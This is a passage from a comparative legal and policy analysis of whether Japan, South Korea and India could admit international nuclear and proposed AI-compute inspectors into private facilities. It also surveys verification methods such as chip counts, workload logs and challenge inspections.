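Article 16 also applies to some extent outside homes. In December 2013, police with arrest warrants but no search warrant forced their way into a newspaper's building in Seoul to look for union leaders. The Constitutional Court ruled in April 2018 that the law they relied on was incompatible with Article 16 because it did not limit such searches to urgent cases. The ruling suggests that a company could invoke Article 16 if inspectors broke into its offices, but it does not overturn the ministry's view, because the case was criminal and involved force.

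In South Korea, inspectors need statutory authority to enter private premises, whether or not they also need a warrant. Article 37(2) of the Constitution allows the state to restrict rights only by statute and only where necessary for national security, public order or public welfare, and does not allow it to infringe their essential content. The ministry concludes that a power of entry must be set out in a statute because the occupier has to tolerate the visit.

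### The seven-day notice rule

South Korea's National Assembly passed the Framework Act on Administrative Investigations in 2007. The Act controls how agencies investigate but does not authorise them to investigate, as the Ministry of Government Legislation explains.

Article 17 of the Framework Act requires written notice at least seven days before an investigation starts. If that rule applied without exception, the NSSC could not meet the Additional Protocol's deadlines of 24 hours or less.

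There are four ways around the rule, apart from an exception for official statistics that has no bearing here:

| Basis for shorter notice | Condition | Use for an IAEA visit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the investigation (Article 17) | The agency judges that notice would defeat the purpose, for instance because someone might destroy evidence | Suits surprise visits, but is harder to justify for a routine stock check |
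| Voluntary cooperation (Article 17) | The occupier agrees | Works only while the occupier agrees |
| A special rule in another statute (Article 3(1)) | Another statute provides differently | Article 98(4) of the Nuclear Safety Act refers to international commitments, which include the treaty's notice periods |
| Security and diplomacy (Article 3(2)) | Publicity would endanger the state or seriously harm its major interests | Difficult to show for an ordinary inspection |

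Under either of the Article 17 exceptions, officials may hand over the document or explain their purpose orally as the investigation begins.

The special-rule argument is the strongest, because treaties that South Korea has duly ratified have the force of domestic law and a specific rule normally prevails over a general one. The NSSC can also argue that the Framework Act does not govern the IAEA, because the Act defines an administrative investigation as one carried out by an administrative agency, and the IAEA is not a South Korean agency. Even if that argument succeeded, the Act would still apply to the NSSC's own officials when they question staff or take samples on the same visit.

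Treaty deadlines are not in themselves an exception under Article 17. The *Enforcement Decree of the Unfair Competition Prevention and Trade Secret Protection Act* (in English on WIPO Lex), however, waives prior notice when officials need to act urgently as well as when evidence is at risk. A similar clause in a law on international inspections would remove the doubt. The seven-day notice rule has evidently not stopped the IAEA from inspecting South Korean reactors unannounced since 2016, but the operators were licensed companies with little reason to object.

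### India: from M.P. Sharma to Puttaswamy

For many years Indian courts gave occupiers little constitutional protection against searches. In *M.P. Sharma v. Satish Chandra* (1954), companies in the Dalmia group challenged searches for documents. Eight judges of the Supreme Court held that a search did not force the companies to testify against themselves. They also refused to read a right to privacy like that in the US Fourth Amendment into the Indian Constitution, because India's drafters had not included one. The police had warrants from a magistrate, so the court did not decide when the state could search without one.

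Even then, the state needed a law to enter a home. In *Kharak Singh* (1962) the court struck down night-time police visits to a man's home because the police regulations behind them were executive instructions, not law.

*District Registrar v. Canara Bank* (decided in November 2004, reported in 2005) matters most for inspectors. An Andhra Pradesh stamp-duty law let the Collector, a local official, authorise "any person" to inspect documents on private premises for signs of unpaid duty. The court struck the provision down because it required no reasonable cause to think that the documents would reveal anything, and because bank customers keep their privacy interest in papers that the bank holds. The judges also objected that "any person" could include people outside government, who would then see customers' affairs. They wanted the state to specify officers by title or minimum rank.

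Section 28 of the SHANTI Act uses almost the same words, "any person authorised", and an IAEA inspector is outside the Indian government. An operator could cite Canara Bank to argue that the section is too vague to admit foreigners. The government could reply that a nuclear licensee, unlike a bank's customers, expects close supervision, and that the IAEA's designation procedure identifies each inspector. This reply is fairly strong for reactors but weaker for an unlicensed laboratory. Rules naming the IAEA would strengthen the government's case, but a court might insist that Parliament itself set the main limits.

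In *Puttaswamy* (2017), nine judges unanimously recognised privacy as a fundamental right and overruled the contrary statements in *M.P. Sharma*. Under the leading opinion, the state may intrude on privacy only if a law authorises the intrusion, the aim is legitimate and the means are proportionate to that aim. The ruling did not create a warrant requirement.

An agreement that the government signs on its own authority fails at the first step, because in India it is not a law that binds private people. In *Maganbhai* (1969), the Supreme Court said that the executive may conclude treaties but needs legislation where a treaty restricts citizens' rights or changes existing law. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons would easily count as a legitimate aim. Proportionality would be difficult to show without a statute, because the court would look for limits on places, records and the use of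 information, and an Indian judge would have to be able to enforce them. A treaty may contain such limits, but the occupier is not a party to it and might not be able to enforce them in an Indian court.

The government can still rely on an executive agreement at its own plants, or where a company consents in a contract. It can also legislate quickly, since Article 253 lets Parliament make laws for the whole country to implement a treaty. The chemical weapons Act of 2000 is a law of this kind, so it meets the first requirement, though nobody appears to have tested its very broad inspection powers for proportionality.

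Indian courts have not settled whether a company has its own right to privacy. A company can invoke the right to equality, which the courts use against arbitrary laws, and Article 300A, which bars the state from depriving anyone of property without legal authority. It can also try to invoke the privacy rights of its customers and staff, as Canara Bank did.

### Whether a foreign official may exercise public power

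Statutes normally give inspection powers to the state's own officials. A list of examples from Japan's Ministry of Justice, *行政調査に関する根拠規定の例*, includes immigration inspectors, who may summon and question people, and municipal staff who check the residents' register. An IAEA inspector who may demand documents, with a fine for refusal, seems to do the same kind of work for an international organisation instead of the state.

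Japan's government has long held that civil servants who exercise public power must be Japanese nationals. In January 2005 the Supreme Court relied on related reasoning when it let Tokyo bar a foreign resident from an examination for management posts. Both positions concern people who join the Japanese civil service, but an IAEA inspector does not join it and cannot give orders to the plant's staff or impose penalties. The Diet has also approved inspectors' entry in a statute, so an occupier would find it hard to argue that the inspectors had usurped Japanese authority.

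The mandatory escort gives Japan's government a further defence because it gives occupiers a remedy. IAEA inspectors have immunity, so an occupier generally cannot sue them, but the occupier can challenge what the Japanese official did and claim compensation from the state. A future law that admitted inspectors without an escort would need to give occupiers a remedy another way. No Japanese court has decided that an escort is constitutionally necessary.

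Article 60 of South Korea's Constitution requires the National Assembly's consent for treaties that restrict sovereignty or concern legislative matters. An agreement giving foreigners a right to enter private buildings probably falls within one of these categories, and perhaps both. If the government signed the agreement as a technical arrangement without the Assembly's consent, critics could argue that it lacks the force of domestic law. With the Assembly's consent, the treaty might itself supply the statutory authority that Article 37(2) requires, although a separate law would be safer.

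South Korea is also strict about who may use coercive powers in the country. If even KINAC's staff may not use them, as Hyung argues, it would be odd for foreign inspectors to do so without express authority. Article 98(4) gives the IAEA that authority, but a new organisation could not rely on it.

The same problem arises in Indian law. In *Canara Bank*, the judges objected mainly to an open-ended delegation of power to "any person". A statute that names the inspecting organisation and describes its inspectors should therefore be much easier to defend in court than a general power to authorise outsiders.

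### Whether findings can support a prosecution

An inspection that began lawfully without a warrant can become unlawful if officials use it to build a criminal case. Japan's Supreme Court held in a January 2004 tax case that officials may not use administrative inspection powers as a means of criminal investigation. Their use of those powers is not unlawful merely because they can foresee that the material might later serve as evidence. If an NRA official accompanying the IAEA happened to find records of illegal dealings, prosecutors could probably use them, but they would have more trouble if the police had suggested the visit.

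South Korea's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in two drug-smuggling cases. In 2013 it held that customs officers could open and test an international parcel without a warrant because they were carrying out an ordinary customs check. In 2017 it required a warrant where officers had opened particular goods and taken the contents to investigate a crime. South Korean courts exclude evidence that officials obtained without due process, so the distinction could affect the outcome of a trial.

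A South Korean official who wants to pass on findings must also satisfy the Framework Act, which forbids using them for other purposes unless another statute allows it. *The Study on Due Process of Law Investigation Procedures* distinguishes three models of how agencies work with prosecutors. In the first, agency officials have police powers. In the second, agencies work closely with prosecutors because a case cannot go to court until the agency refers it. In the third, agencies are separate from prosecutors in both law and practice. Inspections that accompany the IAEA's are easiest to defend under the third model, because an operator has less reason to fear that answering a technical question will start a prosecution.

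Japan and South Korea treat silence differently. The Kawasaki ruling allowed Japan to penalise people who refused to answer tax inspectors, although the right against self-incrimination extends to procedures that directly gather evidence for a prosecution. In South Korea, the Constitutional Court has held that the right to silence also applies in administrative proceedings and protects people who may later become suspects. The Ministry of Government Legislation therefore advises drafters generally to punish only false answers, and to use an administrative fine where they must penalise silence. If prosecutors treated an engineer's silence as a refusal under the Nuclear Safety Act, the engineer could face prison, which would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

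Indian courts have been the most willing to admit evidence. Article 20(3) protects a person "accused of any offence" against self-incrimination. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that someone who answered customs officers' questions before being formally accused could not rely on this protection. In *Pooran Mal* (1973) it held that a court may admit relevant evidence even from an unlawful search, unless the law forbids it. The judges relied partly on the rejection of a right to privacy in *M.P. Sharma*. A defendant could now argue that *Puttaswamy* has removed that support, but the general rule on admissibility remains.

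Prosecutors in all three countries would also struggle to use the international inspectors as witnesses. The IAEA, for example, would first have to waive its inspectors' immunity, and its confidentiality rules would still apply. The national official who escorts them has no such immunity, so a prosecutor would want that official to have taken separate notes and samples.

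## What proposed AI agreements would ask inspectors to do

No AI agreement in force appears to provide for international inspectors. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, relies on reports from its parties and on the oversight bodies each party sets up at home. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on advanced AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November their presidents agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither government has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

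Other governments want an agreement that countries can check. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement by national leaders, asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could "enable verification". Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed it by 22 September (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), but Japan and India had not. South Korea was not on the original list either. On 23 September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed verification systems at a UN Security Council meeting (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

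For now, the details of what inspectors might do come from researchers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections. Wasil and colleagues proposed both in 2024, along with inspections of chip factories. Later papers explain more fully what inspectors would do inside a data centre.

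### The inspectors' tasks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from declarations, much as nuclear safeguards do. Companies would declare their large groups of AI chips and what they use them for. An agreement might require them, for example, to test a powerful model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

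- the declared computing took place as described;
- it complied with the agreed rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale computing;
- nobody has a large undeclared data centre.

"Large" here means thousands of high-end AI chips working for months. Smaller users would mostly escape inspection.

| Task | Nearest nuclear practice | What the occupier must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Count and identify chips | Counting fuel assemblies | Entry to server halls and opening of selected servers |
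| Check power and network connections | Checking a plant against its design | Access to cables, meters and plans |
| Read workload logs | Auditing material accounts | Access to computer records, perhaps including customers' |
| Install monitoring devices | Seals and cameras | Equipment that stays after inspectors leave |
| Interview staff | Questioning operators | Time with engineers, possibly in private |
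| Re-run a sample of computations | Analysing samples in a laboratory | Use of models, code and data under agreed controls |

### Counting chips

The simplest task is to confirm that each data centre holds the chips declared for it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors count the chips and set up cameras to show if any are removed. They think governments could start this immediately.

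Inspectors would first need a list of hardware to check their counts against. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes a confidential hardware report modelled on the inventories that nuclear plants send to the IAEA. It would list chips, processors, memory, storage, and networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the authority to demand such a report.

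Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the chips on the list were missing, checking 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing chip. The inspectors would have to choose the servers themselves, and the operator would probably have to shut some down so that inspectors could open them. Inspectors would also compare the building with its plans, preferably during construction, to check for hidden rooms.

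Baker and colleagues propose tracking samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, so inspectors would visit manufacturers as well as data centres. South Korea would be an obvious destination because two of the three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean.

### Accounting for computing time

Counting chips shows inspectors where they are, but not what they compute. Inspectors could check that by comparing a data centre's capacity with its logs. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its logs cover 6.8 million, the operator has to account for the other 400,000, about the monthly capacity of 560 chips. Those chips may have been idle or under repair, or they may have run something undeclared. The operator would have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for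 a violation.

The logs might also be false, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking them against sensors that measure each chip's power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Undeclared work could show up as declared jobs that seem to run too slowly, higher power use than those jobs need, or a pattern of power use that doesn't fit them. Such measurements are imprecise, so a small amount of undeclared computing could go unnoticed.

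The chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so inspectors would also check the network. A device on the cables could copy a random sample of the traffic, which inspectors would compare with the declared work. The most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that links the chips. Inspectors could not use encrypted traffic without the key.

Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler method that limits the connections themselves. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry answers to users, but it would be too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Inspectors could verify this by examining and monitoring the equipment, without seeing any code.

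The operator may fear that monitoring devices are spying tools, and the inspectors may fear that the operator will tamper with them. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple design, scan the devices and take some apart at random. Tamper-evident cases would protect the devices afterwards. Using one sensor for every chip could require millions of devices, while using one for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

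### Re-running computations

Developers usually save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could pick one interval at random, start from the copy saved at its beginning, and rerun the declared code on the declared data. The result should closely match the copy saved at the interval's end. This takes much less computing than repeating the whole training run, but a dishonest developer might fabricate copies that pass, and researchers have not fully solved that problem.

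The re-run would need computers that both sides trust. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and operates the machines, while the inspected side controls the room, blocks outside communication and checks what people carry out. The developer's model can go in, but only a small amount of agreed information, such as a pass or fail result, can leave.

### Interviewing staff

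Interviews need little new technology and could expose attempts to get around the other checks. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Not all of them would know about a violation, but hiding a large one would normally require many people to stay silent. As AI systems take over more of the work, fewer people will know enough to reveal a violation.

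Baker and colleagues suggest that representatives of the inspected side accompany AI inspectors continuously, as in nuclear arms control. They also want inspectors to have regular contact with employees, who could then report violations confidentially. The escorts could discourage such reports, because few employees would accuse their employer in front of a government representative. An agreement would therefore need to allow private interviews or provide another confidential channel.

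### What physical access can replace

Much of the monitoring technology is immature, but Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often compensate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more cautious in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judging that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. That effort would include installing special verification hardware and building a data centre that both sides could verify.

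These views are compatible because they concern different claims. With enough access, inspectors today could confirm that chips are present, that cables follow an agreed layout, or that a server hall is switched off. They could not reliably determine what a running chip had computed without seeing secrets its owner wants to protect.

The crudest way to close that gap is to switch chips off. Under the control system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, operators would power down any hardware whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. This would suit an agreement to pause AI development, but it would be a very expensive way to enforce a rule about testing models, because the owner would lose the use of the chips.

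### Challenge inspections in a draft treaty

A draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has some of the most specific access rules. It would create an agency to prevent dangerous AI development. Any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the agency's own analysis could also lead to one. A majority of the agency's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection, and the state would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The treaty would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory, though the council could change that limit.

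The 24-hour deadline is much shorter than the five days or so that access can take under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But an inspection under the proposal is easier to block, because it needs a majority in favour, whereas the OPCW's council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote. A state with many allies among the voting members might never be inspected.

During the 24 hours, officials from the agency or a party could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts departing people from inspection, but searching them makes sense for AI because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. However, foreign officials would be searching a company's employees, which is more intrusive than anything in the nuclear agreements. The searches would also miss a transfer over the network,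 which the rules for this period do not expressly mention.

The draft treaty also gives the inspected state some protection. The inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors, who come from lists that the agency helps to maintain. Inspectors may give the council only information that is relevant to the treaty.

### Who inspects under past arms agreements

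Other states or an existing organisation could carry out inspections instead of a new organisation. Under bilateral agreements, states nearly always inspect each other. In multilateral agreements, states inspect each other under 53% of the mechanisms in the Uppsala University dataset that Chennery and colleagues used. A body created by the treaty carries out 26%, and an existing outside body carries out the remaining 21%.

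International bodies carry out 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms, which are used when one state suspects another, but only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues infer that the credibility of these bodies matters in hostile situations. The inference is plausible, but it rests on only 13 cases, and challenge mechanisms are mostly in multilateral agreements, where international bodies are more common anyway. A treaty's challenge mechanism may also never lead to an inspection, as has been the case with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

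Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used the same dataset but counted 33 treaties in it instead of 31. They found that international bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. They therefore recommend continuous monitoring of AI computing, with on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no state would have to accuse another.

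They also point out three limits to the comparison with arms control. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to identify equipment and also judge what a model can do. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need constant revision.

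Japan, South Korea and India might receive inspectors even under an agreement between the United States and China. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that such an agreement would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. In that case, the inspectors could be officials of a foreign government.

### Differences between chips and nuclear material

Nuclear inspection methods work best on the physical parts of AI. Chips, like fuel assemblies, are objects that inspectors can count, film and compare with a list. Their supply chain is also narrow, since one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. But the methods work less well on the computing itself:

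- **Traces.** In South Korea, inspectors found plutonium particles 15 years after the experiment. A finished computation leaves no such residue on the walls or equipment. If nobody recorded the chip's activity and the owner deletes the files, later inspectors may find nothing.
- **Movement.** An operator can stop a job or change it within minutes, or continue it in another country. Moving a reactor's fuel takes equipment and time. Developers can also spread one training run over several smaller data centres.
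- **Copying.** Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but someone can copy a model or a customer's data and leave the original untouched. Even a perfect inventory of chips would not reveal the theft.
- **Thresholds.** The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fairly stable. The computing needed for a given AI capability falls as developers find more efficient methods, so a limit that is safe today may be too high in a few years.

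Nuclear inspectors can also settle many disputes by measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards, but no comparable method reliably predicts what harm an AI system will do. Two inspectors may agree on everything a data centre ran and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. An agreement could reduce such disputes by specifying the tests a model must pass, but the tests might miss the danger.

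The proposed agreements are also weak at finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. The rules could therefore cover a cluster of several thousand chips that satellites might miss. They also cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners but located facilities holding only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a wider search would find more. If an agreement tracked all new chips, inspectors would have to search only for those that already existed when it began.

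### Objections about secrecy and sovereignty

Daley argues that access that reassures a rival also exposes secrets, and that limiting access to protect those secrets leaves the rival less certain. Better AI analysis worsens this tradeoff because it lets inspectors infer more from the same data. Opponents at home can then use any remaining doubt to demand more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspection. The limit of 20 in the draft AI treaty could lead to a similar dispute.

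The main technical proposal for protecting secrets is to have computers examine them instead of human inspectors. Some AI chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which is meant to run an approved test on encrypted data and release only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a determined government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing technologies.

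Procedures can reduce the risk in the meantime. An agreement could limit interviews to agreed questions, and managed access could keep inspectors away from unrelated equipment. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. These measures suit a visit to count chips better than a visit to examine a model, because the model inspectors need to test is itself the secret.

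In a cloud data centre, the operator may not own the models or data on its machines and may be unable to read them, so inspectors might need cooperation from a customer in another country. If inspectors found a violation, they would also have to work out whether the operator or the customer was responsible.

Governments may object to foreign inspectors in private buildings, and even more to foreign control over the chips. Some proposals would have chips stop working unless the inspecting side confirmed compliance, which would let a rival shut down part of a country's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the inspecting side see each permission to keep running but not refuse it. Governments would probably accept visits from an international organisation more readily than visits from a rival's officials, though the organisation could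 take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence a major power gathers.

None of these replies gives inspectors a legal right to enter a building. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and sovereignty problems out of their analysis, and Daley assumes that national law would require laboratories, cloud companies and data centre operators to keep the necessary records.

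## One data-centre inspection tested under the present law of each state

Under present law, the owner of a private data centre could probably keep international AI inspectors out in Japan, South Korea and India, even if the government wanted to let them in. Suppose each state has ratified an agreement that creates a new AI inspectorate but has passed no law to carry it out. The inspectorate gives 24 hours' notice that five inspectors plan to enter a data centre, count the AI chips, read the workload logs and attach a monitoring device. The government agrees to the visit, but the owner refuses.

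No court in the three states appears to have decided such a case, so the outcomes below are inferences from the wording of the laws.

### The three data centres

Company announcements in 2025 described a large AI data centre in each country:

| State | Site | Announced scale | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | A former Sharp display factory in Sakai, near Osaka | About 150 megawatts at first, opening in 2026 | SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms company |
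| South Korea | Ulsan | About 100 megawatts and 60,000 AI chips by 2029, for roughly 7 trillion won | SK Group, with the American cloud company Amazon Web Services |
| India | Visakhapatnam | Gigawatt scale, for about $15 billion over five years | Google, with the Indian companies Adani and Airtel |

A one-gigawatt data centre could run about a million high-end chips, at about 10,000 for every 10 megawatts. Checking 300 of them at random would probably reveal a 1% shortfall, but that shortfall would be 10,000 chips, enough for a large undeclared cluster. Inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips for a 95% chance of noticing 1,000 missing ones. If each check took 10 minutes, five inspectors would need 100 hours each. They would also need the owner's engineers to shut servers down and open them, so a right of entry alone would not let them carry out the checks.

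None of the three states seems to have a law on AI inspections by foreigners. The nearest powers in their AI and computing laws are these:

| | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Promotion Act, Articles 7 and 25 | AI Basic Act, Article 40 | Information Technology Act, section 69 |
| Power | Request cooperation | Investigate on site and demand data | Order access to information in computers |
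| Who may use it | The government | Science ministry officials | Agencies of the central or a state government |
| Precondition | None of substance | Suspected breach of the Act | A ground such as national security or foreign relations |
| Penalty for refusal | None | Apparently none for the refusal itself | Up to seven years in prison and a fine |

### Japan: a duty to cooperate with no penalty

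Japan's AI law provides no power of entry, inspection procedure or penalties. Japanese Law Translation's English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), mostly directs the government to support AI research, train specialists and write guidelines.

Article 7 is the most useful provision for inspectors. It requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with the government's measures ("must cooperate"), whereas Article 6 requires universities and research institutes only to "endeavor" to do so. The measures must follow the Act's principles, which mainly concern promoting AI. But Article 13 also requires the government to take "necessary measures" to ensure that companies develop AI appropriately, in line with international norms, and Article 17 requires it to promote international cooperation. The government could therefore argue that helping an international inspection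 is one of its measures, and that SoftBank has a duty to cooperate.

SoftBank could accept that argument and still refuse, because breaking the duty is not an offence. Article 25(2) lets the AI Strategic Headquarters, a Cabinet body that the Prime Minister chairs, ask private parties for help when it finds this "particularly necessary", but they can decline. A company that only supplies space and electricity might not owe the duty in Article 7, since it may not use AI in its business.

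The government has some informal leverage. It can issue guidance and advice under Article 16, and Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan* says the government may also publish the name of a business that violates its obligations. SoftBank would probably not want that publicity because it deals with the government constantly, but a small company with a valuable secret might accept it.

Other Japanese laws let officials into parts of the building. The Telecommunications Business Act, for example, lets them enter a telecoms company's premises and inspect its equipment and books, but only to enforce that Act. Bringing in AI inspectors would go well beyond that purpose. Article 68 of the Reactor Regulation Act would let the IAEA into the same data centre if the Additional Protocol allowed the visit, but it would not admit any other organisation.

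If the five inspectors got inside and ignored a request to leave, they could be breaking Article 130 of Japan's Penal Code, which makes it an offence to stay in a building without a legitimate reason after being told to go. They could cite the treaty as their reason, or rely on any immunity the agreement gave them. Even then, the police would have no clear ground for making SoftBank open the server halls.

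The AI Promotion Act requires the government to review the Act in light of international trends and make any changes it finds necessary. An inspection agreement would be an obvious occasion for a review.

### South Korea: an investigation power for ministry officials

South Korea comes closest to a usable inspection power, because its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows on-site investigations. When a National Assembly subcommittee approved the bill in November 2024, Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* reported that Article 40 would let science ministry officials enter AI companies' offices and examine ledgers and documents. The ministry can also compel companies to submit data, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*.

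The ministry can use Article 40 only if it suspects a breach of particular duties. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the labelling of AI-generated content, the safety duties for systems trained with very large amounts of computing, and the standards for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and energy. An inspector who only wants to check an international declaration may not suspect a breach of any of these.

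The duties for very large systems are the most promising legal ground for an inspection. Article 32 requires companies to identify and reduce these systems' risks, monitor accidents and report the results to the ministry. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) adds that the Act's enforcement decree limits the duties to systems that also use state-of-the-art technology and whose risks could have broad and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights. No South Korean model had reached the computing threshold when Park wrote.

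The Ulsan data centre would be large enough to train one. If each of its 60,000 chips sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days. If the ministry suspected that a company had trained such a system there without reporting it, it could investigate, and its officials might look at the same logs that the international inspectors want. But the ministry would be investigating the developer, which might be a customer of the data centre. Article 40 covers only "AI business operators", and a company that merely rents out chips may not count as one.

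Even if the investigation were valid, the power to conduct it would belong to the ministry's officials. The Nuclear Safety Act has a special provision for designated foreign inspectors, but the published descriptions of Article 40 include no equivalent. The list of articles from Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025) shows that Article 39 covers delegating authority and entrusting tasks. But South Korean rules restrict even domestic institutes from using coercive powers on the government's behalf, so the ministry would be unwise to entrust those powers to a foreign body. It could instead bring the five inspectors along as technical advisers, but the owner could admit the officials and turn the advisers away.

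The Act's history would help the owner. According to Asia Economy, the ministry told lawmakers that it wanted Article 40 for problems such as deepfake crimes, and the subcommittee added and passed the clause on the same day with little discussion. An aide complained that the state could now investigate companies whenever it liked. The National Assembly can hardly have meant the clause to admit international inspectors.

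The government has a better argument under the ratified agreement, because a treaty that the Assembly has approved might itself authorise entry. The government would still need a statute to punish a refusal.

The AI Basic Act does not clearly fill that gap. The Future of Privacy Forum lists fines for disobeying a corrective order, failing to tell users about AI and failing to appoint a required local representative, but not for refusing entry. The ministry can issue a corrective order once it has confirmed a violation, but the evidence it needs may be inside the data centre it has been refused entry to. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 0.0004% of the announced cost of the Ulsan data centre.

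Timing is a further problem:

- According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year from the Act's start, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. A disputed chip count would not qualify.
- The seven-day notice rule for administrative investigations would apply unless the ministry could use an exception, for instance because someone might delete the logs.
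- The Act exempts AI developed and used only for defence or national security. If a military customer rented part of the data centre, the ministry could not use Article 40 to examine that customer's system, though an AI agreement might well cover it.

The grace period may end in January 2027. The government amended the enforcement decree in July 2026, six months after the decree took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. A later amendment could set out how officials and foreign experts work together on a visit, but a decree would be a weak basis for giving foreigners a right of entry, because the Constitution requires a statute to restrict the owner's rights.

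### India: strong powers over data, reserved for Indian agencies

India's Information Technology Act, 2000 has much harsher penalties than the other two laws. Under section 69, the central or a state government can direct one of its agencies to intercept, monitor or decrypt information in any computer. The person in charge of the computer must provide access and technical help, and faces up to seven years in prison for refusing.

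One ground for a direction under section 69 is "friendly relations with foreign States". India could argue that keeping its promise to admit inspectors serves those relations, and order the operator in Visakhapatnam to produce its workload logs. But only "any agency of the appropriate Government" can receive such a direction, which excludes the international inspectorate. The section also concerns information in computers, so it would not clearly let anyone enter a hall to count chips.

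An Indian agency could collect the logs and pass them to the inspectors, but the government would probably have to amend the interception rules of 2009 first. Those rules restrict what the agency may do with the logs, and they are written for investigations, other security agencies and Indian courts. The inspectors would also receive a copy chosen by the state they were checking, which is much less convincing than reading the logs at the source.

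Other sections of the Act look more promising than they are:

- Section 29 gives "any person authorised" by an official called the Controller access to computer systems. Since a 2008 amendment, it applies only to suspected breaches of the chapter on companies that certify digital signatures.
- Section 69B lets an Indian agency collect network traffic data, but for cybersecurity. This could support a monitoring device on the cables only if an Indian agency ran it for that purpose.
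- Section 70 lets the government declare computers "protected systems" if their failure would seriously harm the country, and say in writing who may use them. The wording does not exclude foreigners. But the authorisation removes a prohibition on access and does not clearly oblige a private owner to cooperate.
- Section 70B makes CERT-In, a cybersecurity team that has operated since 2004, the national agency for responding to incidents and lets it demand information. CERT-In's 2022 directions require data centres and cloud companies to keep system logs for 180 days.

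The last of these could help inspectors without giving them any powers, because more logs would still exist when they arrive. However, the directions concern the logs needed for cybersecurity investigations, which may not show how many chips each customer used or for how long.

The monitoring device is the hardest part of the visit under Indian law. Section 43 of the Information Technology Act makes a person liable for accessing a computer or copying its data without permission from the owner or the person in charge. An inspector who plugged in a device after Google had refused could therefore be liable. India could grant the inspector immunity, but that would not require Google to leave the device in place.

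### Secrecy laws and customer contracts

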